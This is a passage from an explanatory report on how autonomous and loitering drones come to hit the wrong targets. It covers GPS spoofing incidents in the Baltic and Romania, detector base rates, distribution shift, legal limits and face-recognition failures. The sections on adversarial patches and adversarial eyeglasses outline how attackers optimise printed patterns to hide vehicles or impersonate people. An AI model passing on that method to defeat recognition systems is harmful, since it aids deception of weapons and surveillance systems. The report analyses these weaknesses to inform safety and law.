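The test showed that spoofing can work on a drone in flight, but not that it works easily on armed drones. The helicopter depended on civil GPS signals, which anyone can imitate because they are unencrypted, whereas military receivers can use encrypted signals. The researchers also had someone ready to take over, but no one can take over a drone that has lost its radio link.

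In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth surveillance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had overpowered the GPS signal with its own and made the drone land as if it had reached its home base. In the Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, American experts said Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles to do this. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and the US military blamed a malfunction, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*.

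Neither side has published enough to establish why the drone came down. Inside GNSS, a trade magazine, noted that neither the CIA, which operated the drone, nor the Pentagon had explained the loss. The drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage, which Shepard and colleagues attributed to a rough landing. The damage suggests a fairly gentle descent but is little help in identifying the cause. The Texas test made Iran's story somewhat more plausible, but the story still depends on the account of an anonymous engineer whose government had an interest in having it believed.

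### Stray drones over the Baltic

Evidence from the war in Ukraine is more relevant because the drones carry warheads. Ukraine's long-range drones fly along the Baltic coast to reach Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Defense News reported that Russia's spoofing transmitters have a reach of 450 kilometres and that Lithuania counted 36 of them in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. Researchers from Poland and the United States separately traced interference to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

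In late March, drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reported that one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from a port that Ukraine was attacking that night. The strike hurt nobody and the plant kept running, although Estonia's military commander was fairly confident that the drone carried explosives. Another drone exploded in south-eastern Latvia, and one crashed in Lithuania after flying over Belarus.

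On 7 May a drone struck an empty fuel depot in Latvia (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Within a week, the political row led the prime minister to announce her resignation (The Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*). On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia. The Estonian military said there was heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time (Global News, 2026, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*).

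Drones were still entering Baltic airspace in the autumn, including at least four during a single night in November. One alert that night covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. Officials had no reports of injuries, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

Ukraine's foreign minister said his country's investigations had proved that Russia deliberately diverted the drones. Russia denied steering them and accused the Baltic states of helping Ukraine attack. But interference meant only to protect Russian ports could also send drones into neighbouring countries, and Military Times found it unclear whether the diversion was deliberate. It added that some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, far enough for a small navigation error to grow large.

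Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, gave a more cautious account in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He counted 39 drones on 12 days, six of which fell on Estonian territory, including the one the NATO jet destroyed. He listed several possible causes, including mistakes or technical faults in setting the routes, electronic interference, and damage from Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for one drone that had crossed Lithuania and Latvia first.

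Spoofing probably explains some of these flights, given how many transmitters were operating. It is much harder to establish that Russian operators deliberately steered drones into NATO territory, because that requires evidence of intent. The figures also don't give a rate of diversion. Herem compared the 39 with thousands of drones sent against nearby Russian targets, but his count leaves out any that strayed elsewhere or crashed inside Russia.

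### The apartment block in Galați

Spoofing probably played no part in the best-documented strike on a home outside the war zone. On 29 May 2026 a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați, in eastern Romania, and slightly injured two people. About 70 residents left the building, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Romanian investigation confirms Russian origin of Geran-2 drone that fell in Galati*. Antena 3's *Armata publică raportul despre drona rusă care a lovit blocul din Galați* reported that the Romanian defence ministry had identified the drone as a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, with satellite navigation and a warhead equivalent to about 30 kilograms of TNT.

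Adevărul's *Traseul dronei rusești care a lovit un bloc din Galați* used a minister's account to reconstruct the flight of a Russian drone that hit an apartment block in Galați. Radar showed the drone leaving its group near the Ukrainian port of Reni at 1:46 a.m., crossing the border at 1:52 and disappearing at 1:56. President Nicușor Dan said air-defence fire had probably hit it over Reni and changed its path. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building* (2026) reported that a Romanian general said the incident was not an attack on Romania.

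Romania knew less about a drone that had crashed in the same city in April. According to HotNews' *De ce nu a fost detectată dronă rusească prăbușită în municipiul Galați*, the army thought either Ukrainian jamming or damage from air defences had diverted it, but radar had not tracked it. The ministry also matched the May wreckage to four finds in Romania in January and February 2025, which shows the type of drone but not why those drones strayed.

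Similar incidents in Moldova can't count as evidence of electronic diversion, because neither of the two reports on them gives a cause. Ernst's *Russian drone activity intensifies in Moldova and eastern Romania* describes a Shahed that crossed Moldova into Romania in September 2026, reportedly turned back, and started four fires when it crashed in a Moldovan sunflower field. Newsbomb's *Πτώση πέντε ρωσικών drones σε 17 ώρες καταγγέλλει η Μολδαβία* reported that five Russian drones crashed in Moldova within 17 hours in October, injuring one person.

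### What a camera fixes and what it adds

Newer Ukrainian long-range drones carry antennas that filter out spoofing signals, and cameras and inertial sensors that can keep them on course without satellites, according to Defense News. Some Russian drones also carry terrain images, as the wreckage described earlier showed. A transmitter on the ground can't fake the view below the drone, and a good match between that view and the stored images can expose a gradual satellite error that would otherwise pass the consistency check.

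But the camera's view may not match the stored images. Snow hides roads and field edges, and shelling can flatten a village that the images show intact. If every location gets a low match score, the software can report that it has no position, much as it would under jamming. Developers who want the drone to fly in winter may lower the minimum score, which will let more wrong matches through. Open water is worse because it has almost nothing to match, and Ukraine's drone routes to the Gulf of Finland run beside the sea.

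Where the ground looks repetitive, a drone can match its position to the wrong place with high confidence. Suppose a city has near-identical street corners every 100 metres in both directions. With the inertial sensors described earlier, a drone that had a good fix one minute ago needs to search only within about 18 metres, an area that can contain only one such corner. After ten minutes without a fix, it must search within 1,800 metres, an area with about 1,000 of them. A wrong match then gives plausible coordinates, as spoofing does, but without anyone interfering.

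This danger follows from the way the matching works, but it is unclear how serious it is in combat. None of the officials who discussed the Baltic and Romanian incidents blamed them on a camera mismatch.

### What a displaced drone hits

The Baltic and Romanian drones appear to have been heading for targets that people had chosen, so they were probably not autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense. The same position errors could affect a drone that selects its own targets, with different results.

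| Fault | Drone with fixed coordinates | Drone that searches for targets |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming, with poor backup navigation | Drifts and usually misses; may hit something by chance | Misses its search area, or searches only part of it |
| Spoofing | Hits whatever is at the displaced point | Searches the wrong area and may attack there |
| Wrong camera match | Hits the wrong place, perhaps a similar-looking one | Searches the wrong area, perhaps a similar-looking one |

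A drone sent to the wrong place is more dangerous if it searches for its target and civilian vehicles there resemble that target. Suppose there is one such vehicle for every two square kilometres. A drone that dives on a random point and destroys everything within 10 metres has about a 1 in 6,400 chance of hitting one. A drone that searches ten square kilometres will pass about five. If its detector has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 41%. Searching can also prevent a strike. A drone looking for a tank may find nothing similar and break off, whereas one with fixed coordinates would explode anyway.

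One false signal can affect every drone within range, so spoofing could make many drones fail at once, which is known as a common-cause failure. Drones sent to fixed coordinates would then hit several wrong places, or the same wrong place several times if they shared a target. Drones that search for targets could repeatedly strike the wrong things across a district, especially if they all used the same detector.

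Geographic limits offer little protection, because the software applies them using the same false position. In the earlier example, the drone's specification forbade attacks within 500 metres of a hospital. If the position estimate is off by three kilometres, the software will enforce that limit around a point three kilometres from the hospital, and the drone may attack a vehicle at the hospital's entrance.

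## How a drone's camera system picks the wrong target

A drone in the right place can still attack the wrong object if its camera software mislabels what it films. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting program that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, the program in the demonstration video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Such errors can result from the ordinary way an object detector turns an image into a label, even without a coding bug or a false signal.

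### From an image to an attack

A drone's computer receives each image as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The object detector that processes these numbers is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it labelled pictures and adjust its numbers until its output matches the labels. They don't specify what a tank looks like, so the network may rely on the mud around the tank as much as on its gun and tracks. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) calls such cues visual shortcuts, which work on the training pictures but fail elsewhere.

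One widely used detector is YOLOv3, which Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained to find cars from above. Detectors of this type work roughly as follows:

1. The network converts the image into several grids of features, with coarse grids for large objects and fine grids for small ones.
2. At each point on each grid it proposes boxes. Every box gets an objectness score from 0 to 1, which measures how strongly that part of the image resembles anything the developers trained the network to find.
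3. Each box also gets a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "armoured vehicle" or "truck".
4. The software multiplies the objectness score by the best class score, and deletes any box that largely overlaps a higher-scoring box.
5. It compares the remaining scores with a threshold and passes on the boxes that exceed it.

If a box has an objectness score of 0.9 and a class score of 0.8 for "armoured vehicle", its combined score is 0.72. The software passes the box to the attack rule as a target if the threshold is 0.6, but if the threshold is 0.75, the drone flies on. The score measures how closely the object resembles the training pictures, so 0.72 doesn't mean that 72 out of 100 such objects are armoured vehicles. Developers have to check separately how often a given score is right.

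Because the list of classes is fixed, a model can also give a high percentage to an object that belongs to none of them. Many models convert raw class scores into percentages with a function called softmax, which raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all classes. The percentages therefore always add up to 100. Suppose a model has three classes: tank, personnel carrier and military truck. A picture of a tank might produce raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, which softmax converts to 84%, 11% and 4%. A combine harvester resembles none of the three, and might produce raw scores of 0, −2 and −3. Softmax again gives 84%, 11% and 4%, because only the differences between the scores affect the result, so the model labels the harvester a tank with the same percentage as the real tank.

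The system may still reject the harvester if its objectness score is low, but a large vehicle with a cab and a long projecting pipe could easily score highly. Developers can also score each class separately or add a "none of these" class. Either change helps more if the training pictures include correctly labelled harvesters or similar objects.

### Why rare targets lead to wrong strikes

A drone's detector can do well in tests and still pick the wrong vehicle about half the time. Suppose a district has 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. A detector that finds 95% of the military vehicles flags 19 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 980 civilian vehicles, that adds about 20 more, so only 19 of the roughly 39 flagged vehicles are military.

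The reason is that civilian vehicles are so much more common. If *p* is the military share of all vehicles, *s* the share of military vehicles that the detector finds, and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, then the military share of flagged vehicles is:

*ps* / (*ps* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *s* and *f* fixed at 95% and 2%, the result depends entirely on where the drone is searching.

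| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

A drone that performs very well on a front-line road, where half the traffic is military, could pick the wrong target nine times out of ten in a town far behind the front, where few vehicles are military. An army that judged the software by its front-line record would have no warning of this.

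Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that, in the district with 20 military vehicles, a stricter threshold lets the detector find only 70% of them but cuts the false-positive rate to 0.2%. It then flags 14 military and about 2 civilian vehicles, so 88% of the vehicles it flags are military, but it misses six. A looser threshold might find 99% of the military vehicles and wrongly flag 10% of the civilian ones. Compared with the original threshold, that would add less than one military vehicle on average and bring the number of civilian vehicles flagged to 98. The actual trade-off depends on the detector, but developers can't avoid it by adjusting the threshold alone. An army short of successful strikes also has a reason to loosen the threshold, and civilians suffer most of the harm.

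If a loitering munition dives on the first vehicle it flags, each launch in the original example has about an even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A hundred such drones in similar districts would hit about 50 civilian vehicles, even if every component worked normally.

Checking several images before attacking removes errors caused by noise, such as a flicker in the picture, but not errors caused by resemblance. A van that resembles a personnel carrier in one image will usually resemble it in the next, because the van, the light and the detector haven't changed. This makes repeated false positives more likely than they would be if each occurred independently. With independent errors, a vehicle with a 2% chance of causing a false positive in each image would cause three in a row only eight times in a million.

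Self-driving cars provide some evidence of how common false detections are outside the laboratory. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 by cause. Possible false detections accounted for 50% of the crashes and missed detections for 10%. Typically, the self-driving car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist and was hit from behind.

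Her 50% probably overestimates the share of false detections, because about 30% of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, and some of the self-driving cars may have been hit without braking needlessly. Car makers also have good reason to accept some needless braking, since failing to detect a pedestrian is worse. A weapon's developers could instead accept more missed targets to reduce false detections. It is harder to discount her finding that the industry had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, but that false detections emerged as a problem only once the cars were on real streets.

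### When the battlefield differs from the training pictures

The 95% and 2% in the example apply only to images like those in the test, and a battlefield may look different. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a 2026 review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and other Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, says that weather, surroundings and changes in an object's appearance can all cause it, and that even large general-purpose models lose accuracy on unfamiliar images.

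The problem is especially severe for armies because they have few pictures to train their systems on. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that military datasets are often small and sensitive, and that public sources offer little variety. Stein and colleagues had 24 training pictures for each type of vehicle.

As a drone climbs, its camera records more of an object's top and less of its sides, and the object covers fewer pixels. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide will show a 4.5-metre car as about 150 pixels long from a height of 50 metres, but only 15 pixels long from 500 metres. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), which introduced a collection of drone images taken from up to 100 metres, found significant differences in how cars, motorcycles and pedestrians appeared at different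 heights.

*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research, compared how well standard detectors performed on ground-level and aerial images. One detector's accuracy was 50% lower on an aerial collection, and another's was 30% lower on a different one. The collections differ in difficulty as well as viewpoint, so altitude may not explain the whole drop.

Training on aerial images helps, but a model may still work well only within a narrow range of heights. In flight tests reported in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a small detector found people almost without fail between 16 and 25 metres. *TDBench* (2025) tested models that combine vision and language on simulated views from 5 to 150 metres. Accuracy peaked at 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 metres for cars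 and 15 metres for trucks and buses, and generally declined above those heights.

Weather can do as much damage. Woo and Lee applied simulated effects, including snow, rain, fog and changes of brightness, to aerial pictures of cars. Mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, fell from 56.2 to 34.2. Many detectors are never tested this way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that two large collections of video for detecting drones from the ground contain no bad weather, although another collection, of hazy pictures taken from drones, has 383,000 labelled objects.

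van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with grey marks. Some marks imitated rain or snow, while others formed solid bars, like tree trunks in front of the vehicle. One model identified 81% of the clear pictures correctly. When bars hid about 80% of the image, its accuracy dropped by 21.6 percentage points. When streaks of rain hid the same proportion, it dropped by 60.2 points, to about 21%. Heat maps from another model offer a partial explanation. Under heavy rain, that model relied mostly on the background, but when a solid block hid part of the picture, it still relied on the visible part of the vehicle.

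The improvement from extra training on the 18 vehicle types was misleading. With one method, accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but average accuracy across all levels of snow, from none to complete cover, rose only from about 30% to about 32% (calculated from the published scores). A customer who tested the model in good weather would see a gain of 32 points, most of which would disappear in a blizzard.

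Neither experiment tested the effects of smoke or battle damage. Thin smoke would probably act like fog, and thick smoke like a solid bar. Damage could be worse, because it alters the object itself. Fire strips a bus of its paint and windows, and a personnel carrier that has lost its wheels may no longer match any picture in the training data.

Developers often fill gaps in their data with synthetic images, which can introduce a distribution shift of their own. *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models* (2025) describes detectors that were trained to find people using synthetic images and then tested on real drone footage. Their mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, ranged from 18.6 to 64.6 across four collections of footage. Making the synthetic images more realistic raised the lowest figure to 32.7. Synthetic images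 are more useful as a supplement to real ones, and Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which adding simulated vehicles to a small set of real images improved detection.

Synthetic images can also be useful in tests. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared four systems for spotting debris on roads and found that they ranked in the same order on synthetic and real images. But in an audit of five other uses, the synthetic images contained too few small targets, which are often the hardest to detect from the air.

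A loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily cause wrong strikes. In fog most scores will probably fall, and the drone won't attack a vehicle whose score falls below the threshold. The mAP figures combine missed objects with false detections, and the test of 18 vehicle types included no civilian vehicles, so neither shows how often bad weather would make a drone mistake a civilian car for a target.

Missed targets can contribute to wrong strikes if the drone keeps searching. In the district with 20 military vehicles, suppose fog halves the share of them the detector finds but leaves the false-positive rate at 2%. The detector now flags 9 or 10 military vehicles and still about 20 civilian ones, so two-thirds of its targets are wrong instead of half. If the false-positive rate also tripled, about 86% would be wrong.

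### Patches, camouflage and decoys

An enemy can also cause a distribution shift on purpose. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that changes a detector's output, though a person would usually still recognise the object. To design one that hides a car, attackers start with an arbitrary pattern, paste it digitally onto pictures of cars, and run the detector. They calculate how each colour in the pattern affects the objectness score, adjust the colours to lower it, and repeat. Woo and Lee also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

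This procedure requires the detector's internal numbers. An enemy might get them from a crashed drone, since investigators have recovered computers and code from wreckage in Ukraine. A pattern that worked against one drone should work against every drone with the same detector.

In the digital tests, a roof patch with an optimised pattern cut mAP from 56.2 to 6.0. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20.0, so covering the roof with almost anything accounted for most of the drop, although Woo and Lee attribute such drops mainly to the optimised pattern. The optimised pattern had a clearer advantage on the objectness score, which it reduced by 73% on average, compared with 29% for the random one.

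The physical tests used three cars, with either a paper patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof or long strips on the ground. Cameras about 40 metres up filmed a side street, and a drone about 60 metres up filmed a car park, producing 7,351 video frames in total. In the side street, the roof patches lowered the average objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, so a score of 0.9 would fall below 0.31. The strips had lowered the score most in the digital tests, but in the side street they left it at 43% to 75% of normal. Roof patches were also less reliable in the car park, where one left the score at 75% of normal.

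Woo and Lee credit these physical results to an earlier work in their table, so the measurements may predate 2026. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) had already described printing patches to hide cars from an aerial detector, and noted that previous attempts on aerial images had been purely digital. Hiding parked cars with paper patches is also easier than hiding a column of vehicles under fire, where dust and damage would soon alter the pattern.

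All of these patches make a target harder to detect. This leads directly to misses, which is what an army hiding its tanks wants. But the patches also affect a searching drone the same way fog does. If they hid all 20 military vehicles in the district and left the civilian ones unchanged, every vehicle the detector flagged would be civilian.

Ordinary camouflage can also make a detector miss a vehicle or label it as something else. Stein and colleagues tested detectors on 303 pictures of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which works against several types of sensor. Detectors trained on uncamouflaged vehicles did much worse. Adding computer-generated camouflage to the training pictures raised mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multispectral camouflage.

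Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles usually remained visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The seven types in the camouflage test included the German Leopard 2, the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90, so a drone that mistook one type for another could attack its own side's tank.

To make a drone strike a civilian object, an attacker has to raise the object's score instead of lowering it. Popular Science described two experiments that had this effect on other kinds of vision software. In one, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In the other, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the software identified the apple as an iPod.

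These experiments show that a cheap physical change can produce a specific wrong label, but they don't show that it would work on a drone's detector from hundreds of metres away. The method for designing patches should also work for producing a wrong label, since attackers need only adjust the colours to raise the detector's score for that label. The aerial tests described here did not try this, so the evidence for hiding a vehicle from a drone is much stronger than the evidence for disguising a bus as a tank. Most armies would also gain more from protecting their own vehicles than from such a disguise, although one that wanted to discredit an enemy's drones could benefit from a strike on a bus.

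Decoys are a much older way to attract an attack. An inflatable tank can fool a person as well as a detector, so it isn't an adversarial example. If the district also contained 40 decoys and the detector flagged them as readily as real tanks, it would flag 38 of them, and only a quarter of all flagged objects would be real military vehicles. Most attacks on decoys would waste a munition without hurting anybody. The danger to civilians depends on where the defenders put the decoys, because a warhead that hits one beside a house still damages the house.

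### Can developers foresee the failures?

Developers can train a detector on fog, netting and patches once they know about them, but *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR (Holland Michel, 2021), argues that some failures will always be unforeseen. Autonomous systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used to develop them. War is too varied and hostile to supply such data reliably, so these systems will sometimes fail in ways that nobody predicted.

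Popular Science illustrated the argument with an infrared sensor that detects heat from several radiators close together and identifies it as a group of people. Soldiers would know to look out for this error if it had appeared in testing, but otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the attack. Colijn and Podar (2025), of the campaign group Encode Justice, similarly argue that even comprehensive testing can't capture every risk.

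The argument is convincing about particular failures but less convincing about how often failures occur. A developer who had never thought of radiators could still estimate the detector's overall error rate by testing it in many real buildings. That estimate would apply only to buildings like those in the test, so the disagreement is largely about how closely a test can resemble the place where the drone will operate. Holland Michel's statement that autonomous systems are unique in this respect is also too strong, because nobody had planned for a Patriot battery to run for 100 hours, and its software used no machine learning.

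One way to reduce these errors is to narrow the drone's task. A drone that may attack only tanks, in an area that most civilians have left, will encounter fewer kinds of object, and its developers can test a larger share of them. If 940 of the district's 980 civilian vehicles had left, the same detector would flag 19 military vehicles and about one civilian vehicle, so 96% of its targets would be military. A narrow class such as "tank" should also produce fewer false positives than "truck", because few civilian vehicles look like tanks.

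Holland Michel partly accepts this approach. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), he and two colleagues concluded that limited autonomy, for specific tasks under specific conditions, could be feasible and lawful, but that systems performing every step of a mission autonomously were probably neither. He also warned Popular Science that flawed data can defeat a restriction. For example, incomplete data about a building could lead a weapon meant only for machines to attack people. Geographic limits have a similar weakness, since a spoofed drone applies them in the wrong place, and villagers may return to an area after the commander has approved it.

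Restrictions therefore reduce the number of wrong strikes but do not eliminate unforeseen ones. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to blame anyone for a specific fault that nobody could have anticipated. But everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, which may be reason enough to expect some kind of harm. A commander should expect a detector to make mistakes, for example, but might not foresee that it would mistake radiators for people.

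### Why a correct label is not enough

A drone that identifies every object correctly could still attack unlawfully, because the law also considers people's behavior and condition. The law of war prohibits attacks on anyone who has clearly surrendered, or who is too badly wounded to fight, provided that they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. A detector that recognizes only tanks and soldiers could miss that a tank's crew is surrendering or that a soldier is badly wounded.

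A drone can label a vehicle correctly and still choose the wrong target, because the type of vehicle doesn't always show who is using it. A captured army truck may be carrying families out of a besieged town, and a school bus may be carrying soldiers to the front, which can make it a lawful target. A drone that always attacks army trucks and always spares buses would be wrong in both cases.

The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, a requirement known as proportionality. A tank that is a lawful target on an empty road may be unlawful to attack beside a crowded clinic. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) lists proportionality and the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians among the main grounds for objecting to autonomous weapons. It adds that both requirements leave the responsibility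 of commanders and operators unclear.

These cases would further lower the share of lawful targets in the original example. If two of the 19 correctly flagged vehicles had surrendering crews and a third was a military ambulance, only 16 of the 39 flagged vehicles, or 41%, would be lawful targets. A test that scored only the labels would count all 19 as successes.

A correct label is strong evidence that a tank or warship is a military objective, because these have hardly any civilian use. Pickup trucks and people are much harder to judge, because the label gives little indication of whether they are military or civilian.

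Developers could try to train a detector to recognise white flags and raised hands. But they would have few pictures of real surrenders to train it on, and soldiers surrender in many ways, sometimes lying down or without a flag. From 100 metres up, the camera described earlier records about 17 pixels per metre, so a raised hand would also be only about three pixels across.

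## What face-recognition spoofing shows about targeting people

The label "person" doesn't show whether someone is a lawful target, so an army might load a drone with photographs of particular people, such as enemy commanders, and let it attack only when it recognises one of them. Researchers have studied how face recognition fails, both by accident and when someone tries to fool it. Most of their experiments used phones, building entrances or online services, so applying the results to drones takes some care.

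### How software matches a face

Most modern systems work roughly as follows:

1. A detector finds the face, and the software rotates and crops the picture so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions.
2. A neural network turns the cropped picture into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, called an embedding. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person and different lists for two people.
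3. The software compares the new list with each stored list and calculates a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match.

A common score is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Suppose each list has only three numbers. The stored photograph of a wanted man gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), a new photograph of him gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), and one of a stranger gives (0, 0.8, 0.6). All three lists have length 1, so the wanted man scores 0.96 and the stranger 0.64. A threshold of 0.7 classifies both correctly. But if poor light and a turned head reduce the wanted man's score to 0.6, the software will miss him. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would match him again, but it would also match the stranger.

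A system that mistakes a stranger for its target has made a false match. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) defines the false match rate as the probability that a system accepts images of two different people as a match. As with the vehicle detector, raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the system miss more genuine targets.

A strict threshold can make a system miss many of the people it is meant to recognise. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognise 143 people. With a threshold of 0.90, it accepted 92% of genuine faces and had a false acceptance rate of 0.4%. Raising the threshold enough to eliminate false acceptances cut the share of genuine faces it accepted to 41%, which they considered unusable. An army might tolerate that many missed targets to protect bystanders, but it would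 need more flights to find each wanted person.

### Wrong matches without an attacker

Suppose a drone films 10,000 passers-by and compares each with a list of 100 wanted people. That makes a million comparisons. If the false match rate is one in 100,000, about ten will produce a wrong match, even though nobody has tried to fool the software.

This calculation assumes that none of the passers-by is on the list, that the software uses one picture of each person, and that every comparison has the same false match rate. Ten is the average number of wrong matches, so one crowd might produce six and another fourteen. Ten wrong matches may also involve fewer than ten passers-by, because one man may resemble two brothers who are both on the list.

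The average number of wrong matches is the number of people seen times the length of the list times the false match rate. The figures in the last column below also depend on the assumption that the comparisons are independent.

| People seen | People on the list | Average wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | About 10% |
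| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A loitering munition can strike only once. But if an army sent 50 of them, each over a different crowd of 10,000 people, with the same list of 100 wanted people and none of them present, nearly every munition would wrongly match someone to the list and attack. If all 50 searched the same streets, they would tend to select the same few lookalikes.

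The results are only slightly better when some wanted people are present. If five of them walked past and the software recognised four, it would report four correct matches and about ten wrong ones. The vehicle detector described earlier did badly where military vehicles were rare for the same reason. A short list and a nearly empty area help far more, and an army can control the length of the list.

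Real conditions could easily be worse than the example. A drone films each person many times, which adds chances for a false match, although successive pictures of the same face mostly give the same result. A wanted man's relatives are more likely than strangers to match him, and people who live in his village may well be related to him.

### Evasion and impersonation

People who deliberately fool face recognition are trying either to avoid being recognised (evasion, which Sharif and colleagues call dodging) or to pass for a particular other person (impersonation).

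Impersonation leads more directly to a wrong strike, because a drone that matches a civilian's face to a wanted commander's will attack the civilian. Few people would disguise themselves as someone an army wants to kill, so a third party would probably have to arrange the impersonation, for instance by giving specially printed glasses or caps to people who did not know their purpose. Putting the wrong photograph on the target list would have the same effect with much less effort.

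Evasion normally leads to a miss, but a badly designed rule can turn it into a strike on the wrong person. Suppose the drone attacks whoever in a group best matches the wanted man's face, with no minimum score. If he hides his face, somebody else becomes the best match and is attacked. A minimum score prevents most such errors if the developers set it high enough.

### Glasses and masks, 2016 and 2017

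Sharif and colleagues designed patterned eyeglass frames that caused face-recognition networks to misidentify the wearer. They adjusted the colours in up to 300 rounds, much as in the method for the vehicle patches described earlier. To make the frames work outside the computer, they also used many photographs of each wearer and shifted and rotated the frames slightly at every step. They printed the pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and stuck it to real glasses.

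Three of the researchers wore the frames in tests on two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. For evasion, a picture counted as a success if the network gave any other person a higher probability than the wearer. The wearers succeeded in 97% to 100% of pictures in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the ordinary frames never worked, and the wearer needed larger ones to reach 80%.

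Impersonation was much less consistent. Each wearer tried to pass for one randomly chosen person on each network.

| Network | Wearer | Target of the impersonation | Success without a threshold | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Second author | First author | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | First author | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
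| 143 people | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

With the threshold in place, two of the six disguises worked in every picture and two never worked. A threshold therefore offers some protection against deliberate attack, but how much depends heavily on who is impersonating whom.

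The wearers had favourable conditions. They knew the networks' internal numbers, and they stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. The networks also chose from a fixed list of people instead of comparing embeddings. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that a street camera would be harder to fool, because the wearer might not control the light or the distance.

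The researchers also tried to fool Face++, a commercial service whose internals they did not know. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. However, the glasses existed only in the digital pictures.

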